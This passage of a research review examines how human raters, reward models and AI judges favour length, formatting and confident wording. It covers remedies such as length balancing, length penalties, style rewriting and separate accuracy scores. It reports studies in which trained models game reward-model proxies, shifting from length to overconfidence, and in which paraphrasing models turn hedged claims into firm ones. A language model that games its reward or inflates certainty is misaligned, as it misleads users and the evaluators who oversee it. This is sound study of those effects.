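When extra words added little, the majority of raters chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters chose it 60.1% of the time on average. In the formula for cue bias from the first section, the weight for length was negative for these raters and positive for the reward models.

This result supports only limited conclusions. It rests on 89 votes, 30 of them for the longer version, from raters who had to pass a screening test and justify their choices. Arena's visitors don't have to do either. The rewriting also changed more than length. In a published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to include "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification", along with a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. Raters may have disliked the stiff wording more than the length.

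Bharadwaj and colleagues made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across these four features and length, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with 0.36 for a reward model's choices. Reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it about 21% of the time. The exception was lists, where people chose the more structured version about as often as reward models did (89.5% of the time), which fits the evidence on formatting in earlier sections.

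Synthetic labels are a second source of the preference for length. In Singhal's comparison they favoured longer answers most, perhaps because a model that has been told to be unhelpful writes less. Hu and colleagues found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 widely used preference datasets. They took this as a sign of bias in human labelling, but by their own account a reward model labelled one of the datasets and GPT-4 wrote some of the text in others. The imbalance is common, but their survey does not establish how much of it people caused.

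Hu and colleagues attribute part of the preference for length to the information that longer answers carry. They had GPT-4 write concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and ten popular reward models all scored the detailed ones highest (4.09 on average), the ordinary ones next (3.23) and the concise ones lowest (1.16). But when GPT-4 was the judge, an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won.

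Human raters thus seem to cause a modest part of the bias towards length. Their labels favour the longer response six to eight points more often than chance, and at least some of that preference is for content. The larger increase comes later, when a reward model learns length more readily than any other feature and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest. Balancing the labels for length tests this account, because it would remove the bias if the labels were the only cause.

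### Balancing the data and penalising length

Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs of answers until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every difference in length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward–length correlation, before and after | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Accuracy of the reward model, before and after | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
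| Wins against the model from standard training | Training failed | 57% | 44% |

On Stack, the remedy worked well. The new model's answers were shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens against 203), and the simulated judges still preferred them to the output of standard training. On WebGPT, the reward model lost its preference for length but also almost all its accuracy, so it had learned little else. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed even though longer answers no longer won more often, so some of the preference must have come from something other than the imbalance in the labels.

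Adding pairs did less harm than removing them. In one variant, the researchers paired an answer with an answer to a different prompt and labelled the relevant answer as better. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. But the results after reinforcement learning were uneven. The new models won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with models trained the standard way on the three datasets.

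To counter the preference for length, Bharadwaj and colleagues added 1,000 training pairs in which GPT-4o had padded the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the unpadded, originally preferred one. The share of test pairs in which the reward models chose the longer version fell by about 15 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 17.8 to a rise of 11. The reward models had learned to pick longer answers less often, but it is unclear whether their choices matched people's any better. The same treatment for lists and flattery slightly increased disagreement with people, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did.

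A simpler method is to penalize length directly. Singhal and colleagues tried several forms of this penalty, but on WebGPT and Stack the training failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons against those from standard training. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model halved the length of WebGPT answers and lowered their win rate to 45%.

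### Letting the prompt decide the length

A length penalty lowers the score for every extra word, even when the prompt calls for a full explanation. Several newer methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to track length and one trained to be independent of it. Developers then discard the length output and train the language model on the other. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the ODIN team reported better answers at equal length, but Bu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method on WebGPT data and found no advantage over standard training.

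Bu and colleagues also tested prompts for which raters had favoured the longer answer. Both ODIN's approach and length balancing more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts. Their own method, ALBM, keeps the length output and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred ALBM's answers in 37% of comparisons and those from standard training in 28%, and the rest were ties. ALBM's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. These results came from a single training run, and GPT-4o may itself be biased by length.

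Response-conditioned modelling, which Cai and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, also aims to separate preferences about content from requirements about length. Lamparth and colleagues report that the method improved results after reinforcement learning. Cai's team checked the reward model for a bias towards formatting, but not whether the language model trained with it used more formatting.

### When training moves to another cue

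That missing check matters because a language model that can no longer earn reward through length may learn to earn it in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and demonstrated it in May 2026. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a current 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions that required a written answer and a stated probability of being right. The AUC in the last row measures, as before, how well that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

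| Points lost per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became much worse at trivia and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both.

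The name "substitution" fits the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but confidence rose by only four points, and the drop in accuracy accounted for about four-fifths of the growth. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, so training shifted from length to confidence. They did not test whether the reward model's scores depended on confidence in this run, so the penalty may simply have damaged the model's recall. The accuracy of 41% has a confidence interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one language model and one reward model.

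Other evidence suggests that length bias can persist or change direction after a correction that appears to work. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that subtracts the trend in reward against length across many prompts. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model went from mildly favouring longer answers to more strongly favouring shorter ones.

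Lamparth and colleagues also prove that making this kind of test larger can't fix it. No measurement on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a remedy that removed a bias from one that moved it to another cue, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because the fixed set doesn't contain the answers that the newly trained model will write. A developer has to train the model, collect its answers, and measure their quality together with several cues the remedy did not target.

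None of the 30 published remedies in Lamparth's survey was shown to improve the final answers without introducing a new bias. Five made answers worse in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only in Lamparth's own re-tests. Another 12 improved the final answers but weren't tested on enough other cues to rule out a new bias. The studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate the remedy's effect on the final answers. Nobody can yet tell how many of these remedies replaced one bias with another, so the survey doesn't show that they failed.

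### Confident wording

Much less is known about confident wording than about length. Lamparth and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models score the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher. They also cite Fein and colleagues (2026), who found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Both findings are consistent with the test by Zhou and colleagues, in which a reward model gave lower scores to hedged openings that contained no answer.

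A penalty for length could remove hedges along with padding, because models tend to add qualifications when they are unsure, which makes their answers longer. Lamparth and colleagues expect this but did not count hedges in their models' ordinary answers. None of the 30 remedies they surveyed came with a measurement of how confident the trained model's answers were.

Training on a reward model that favours confidence may not always produce a more confident language model. In Lamparth's runs without a length penalty, average stated confidence was 81% before training and 80% after. However, those runs lasted only 600 steps, and a stated probability differs from the assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues linked to RLHF.

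## Evaluation protocols that try to neutralize surface cues

Evaluators can correct a reward model after raters have responded to tone, polish and length, but they can also change what raters see or what question they answer. They can rewrite both answers in one style, compare answers of similar length, or ask for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Arena's style control instead adjusts votes after they are cast, and such adjustments may barely change a ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that in a French counterpart of Arena, models' ratings with and without a correction for formatting had a correlation of 0.985.

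### Rewriting both answers in one style

In *style normalization*, an evaluator uses a language model to rewrite every answer in the same style without changing its content. Someone then checks that the content is the same, and raters see only the rewritten versions. If formatting is the only concern, the evaluator can delete the headings, lists and bold type and keep the words as they are.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compares research ideas from people with ideas from an AI system. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics with the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the lead author checked every human proposal for lost content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right 50%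 of the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of each idea. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones, and possibly a little less feasible. Because of the rewriting, the AI's prose style probably doesn't explain its higher novelty ratings. But nobody rated the proposals as originally written, so the study doesn't show how much the rewriting changed the scores.

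The evidence on formatting is more direct but comes from a very small sample. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one in Markdown and one in prose, and chose the Markdown answer in 57% of their 60 decisions, a split that chance could easily produce. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Stripping the formatting from those answers would therefore have changed the AI judges' verdicts much more than the people's. But people strongly preferred lists in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the effect on human votes probably depends on the answers.

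Zhang and colleagues give examples of formatting reversing an AI judge's ranking. In each, GPT-4 initially ranked one answer below another that was more rigorous or went deeper. After the researchers added bold type to the losing answer, and in one case lists, GPT-4 ranked it first.

Using a model to rewrite the words as well is riskier, because the rewriting can improve a text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement, though in many cases they preferred the human original. A clumsy answer probably gains more from revision than a polished one. That helps if style shouldn't count, but it can also hide a confusing explanation that readers of the original answer would still face.

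### How a rewrite turns "may" into "is"

Rewriting can also change the claims that raters are supposed to judge. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a sentence in a radiology report named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A small language model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the cause. A doctor who graded only the paraphrase would blame the radiologist for the model's error.

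Belem and colleagues call this *certainty distortion*. For each text and its rewrite, they define

δ = certainty expressed in the rewrite − certainty expressed in the original

and report the share of texts for which δ is not zero. GPT-5.4 mini judged which text in each pair sounded more certain, and saw every pair in both orders. People agreed only weakly with one another on this question. Over 240 pairs, however, the model's verdicts matched the consensus of the human judges better than a typical judge's verdicts did.

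Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time. They changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings and 24.3% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen for wording such as "suggests", so the rate for ordinary reports may be lower. Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B did both about equally often on the scientific findings.

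Larger models are not clearly safer. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29.1%. Distortion rose by 9% to 20% at temperature zero, mostly because the models strengthened more claims. At that setting a model always picks its most likely next word, and evaluators have good reason to use it because it makes a rewrite easier to reproduce.

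Better instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the average share of paraphrases that distorted scientific findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models then strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. Such errors might cancel out in a ranking based on thousands of answers, but a rater comparing one pair would still often judge a claim that the original writer had not made.

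*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of whether people or AI contributed the ideas in peer reviews, includes a prompt that forbids hedges and aims for sentences of 12 to 25 words. Removing hedges makes sense when the goal is to hide who wrote a sentence, but in a test of quality it changes the claim being judged. It will probably raise the score from a rater who doesn't check the claim, because hedged answers tend to get lower ratings. If the claim is false, a rater who does check it will find a firm false statement where the writer had only called something possible.

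*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a way to test for such damage. The study concerns language models that decide on complaints. The researchers take a strengthened and a weakened version of each complaint, rewrite both in a standard style and calculate

retention = (gap between the two decisions after rewriting) / (gap without rewriting)

For chatbot answers, evaluators could compare ratings of a correct answer and a copy with a planted error. If raters scored the correct answer 1.0 point higher before rewriting and 0.6 points higher afterwards, retention would be 0.6, meaning the rewriting hid 40% of the difference.

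### Comparing answers of similar length

Length matching controls for length without rewriting the tested answer. AlpacaEval uses the same reference answers regardless of the tested answer's length. For AdapAlpaca, a modified version, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000. The evaluator picks the reference in the same range as the tested answer and asks a judge to choose between the two.

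Hu and colleagues tried this with human judges, using answers that GPT-4 had written under different instructions. The table shows how often those answers beat the reference.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Fixed reference (AlpacaEval) | Reference of similar length (AdapAlpaca) |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

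With the third instruction, GPT-4 was 16.7 points above an even split against the fixed reference but only 8.9 points above it against a reference of similar length, so almost half of the gain disappeared. Concise answers did much better but still lost 70% of the time, possibly because they left out useful content or were well under the 200 words allowed for the reference.

The regression that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval gave the concise answers a corrected win rate of 35.2%. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure because people had preferred those answers only 10.8% of the time, but that figure includes people's own preference for length. When the references were of similar length, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time, much closer to the corrected rate.

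Hu and colleagues then measured how much of the gain from preference training depends on length. They compared the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Win rate on AlpacaEval, before → after | Win rate on AdapAlpaca, before → after | Share of the gain lost, in percentage points | Share of the gain lost, on the Bradley-Terry scale |
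|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.60% → 8.33% | 5.84% → 9.04% | 32% | 47% |
| 13 billion | 4.35% → 10.82% | 8.07% → 13.17% | 21% | 44% |
| 70 billion | 7.34% → 15.67% | 10.94% → 17.90% | 16% | 33% |

The last two columns differ because the models started from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, and the same gain in points means a smaller improvement in the odds of winning when the starting rate is closer to 50%. A rise from 4% to 8% roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 40% to 44% increases them by about 18%. On either measure, at least half of the improvement remained. GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons, so its biases could have affected both.

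Length matching works badly when the right answer is short. In one of Hu's examples, a user asked whether a tweet that called a woman an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 answered in about 600 words and, as the judge, preferred its answer to a reference of about 190 words, while people preferred the reference. AdapAlpaca replaced the reference with another answer of about 600 words, and people and GPT-4 then agreed on the winner. Hu and colleagues treat that agreement as a success, but the new comparison can't capture people's preference for the shorter answer, because both answers are too long. It would not penalize a model for writing 600 words about every tweet.

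AdapAlpaca's length ranges are also wide. Wu and Aji's 50-word and 100-word answers would both fall between 0 and 200 words and count as matched, although crowdworkers consistently preferred the longer ones.

Evaluators can select existing texts of similar length instead of writing new references. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) limited its human-written articles to between 250 and 400 words because language models had written about 335 words on average. The 99 participants compared articles that averaged 351 words with ones that averaged 334. This method leaves every text as its writer intended, but it excludes explanations as short as 100 words, which may have been the best ones.

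### Scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language apart

Another approach is to leave the answers unchanged and ask judges about one quality at a time, an idea Wu and Aji borrowed from translation research. In their Multi-Elo system, a judge compares the same two answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each criterion has its own Elo ratings. An answer can then win on helpfulness and lose on accuracy, and judges don't have to decide how much each should count.

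Judging accuracy separately helped GPT-4. When it gave a single overall verdict, it rated the long answer with several minor errors above the short correct one, but on accuracy alone the short answer scored 1158 and the long one 993. GPT-4 could evidently find many of the errors but had given them too little weight in its overall verdict.

Crowdworkers did not improve significantly. On accuracy, they rated the short answer with several major errors at 955 and the short correct answer at 963, so the correct answer should win about 51% of the time. The experts' accuracy ratings stayed close to their overall ratings, so they were probably already putting accuracy first. They also rated longer answers as more helpful, which is reasonable when the extra words contain advice.

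The crowd probably did poorly because asking a separate question about accuracy doesn't give raters the knowledge or time to answer it. Raters who can't tell whether a claim is true fall back on their general impression. Similarly, when Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, raters reported extra factual errors. Error marking worked for professional translators because they knew both languages and had the source text.

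HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, also scores correctness and verbosity separately. A developer who trains a reward model on it can give correctness a positive weight and verbosity a zero or negative one. With a single score, the developer can't tell whether a rater liked an answer for its facts or its length.

Evaluators can also separate style from content when they test a reward model. *WorldPM* (2025) combines the difference between a model's scores for two answers with the difference in the answers' style features. Every model then gets as much help from style as it can use, so the remaining differences between models should reflect content. The adjustment changed the results more for larger reward models and for those trained on more data, which the researchers take as a sign that these models had come to rely less on style.

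*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, suggests that careful data collection may not prevent length from influencing the labels. A language model trained with its English reward model wrote more headings, lists and bold text. The paper suggests that the English data may have favoured longer responses.

### One pair under all three remedies

The question in this example is how best to deal with stress. Answer A is 43 words long and based on a correct answer from Wu and Aji. It recommends exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep and support from friends, family or a professional. The advice that meditation "may help" was added for this example. Answer B is based on their answer with minor errors, which advises sleeping for ten hours and meditating with "a professional like John Zen", a name that GPT-4 made up. In this example, B is also 100 words long and has a firm tone,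 bullet points and bold headings.

The following weights are invented. On the Bradley-Terry scale, layout gives B an advantage of 0.2, its firmer tone another 0.2 and its length 0.7, which is about what halving a correct answer cost with crowdworkers. Finding the two errors is worth 0.9 to A. A rater who misses them prefers B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7))) ≈ 75%

For a rater who finds the errors, the sum falls to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. Suppose also that the cues count half as much when raters are asked only about accuracy. The table shows how often B, the answer with the errors, would win.

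| | Rater misses the errors | Rater finds the errors |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 75% | 55% |
| Both answers in one style | 67% | 45% |
| Both answers the same length | 60% | 38% |
| Same style and same length | 50% | 29% |
| Question about accuracy only | 63% | 41% |

Each remedy changes the verdict of the rater who finds the errors in B, because she already knows B is wrong and, without a remedy, the surface cues only slightly outweigh that knowledge. If a rater misses the errors, no remedy leads her to prefer A. At best she calls a tie, when the answers look alike and nothing else separates them.

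Each remedy removes only some of the cues. Rewriting both answers in one style removes differences in layout and polish. It can also remove a difference in tone by changing A's "may help" to "helps", but this hides a real difference in what the answers claim and makes A worse if its caution was justified.

Matching the length removes only the advantage of length, and it requires someone to change one of the texts. Expanding A to 100 words means adding advice that its writer did not give, and cutting B to 43 words could remove one of its errors. Asking separate questions leaves all the cues in place, and it reduces their influence on the accuracy score only if the rater can keep her general impression out of that score.

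These procedures change how the answers look, which answers the rater compares or how she records her opinion. They can keep surface cues from distorting her judgment of the facts, but they don't give her the information about stress, sleep or John Zen that she needs to make that judgment.

Checking the research ideas that Si and colleagues normalized took a lot of work and changed the verdict. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from people and from an AI, each spending more than 100 hours on the work. Other experts then reviewed the resulting short papers without knowing the source of the ideas. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher than the AI's, though with so few projects, some of the reversal could be chance. Checking a chatbot's advice on sleep takes only minutes, but raters who earn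 a few pence per comparison rarely do it.
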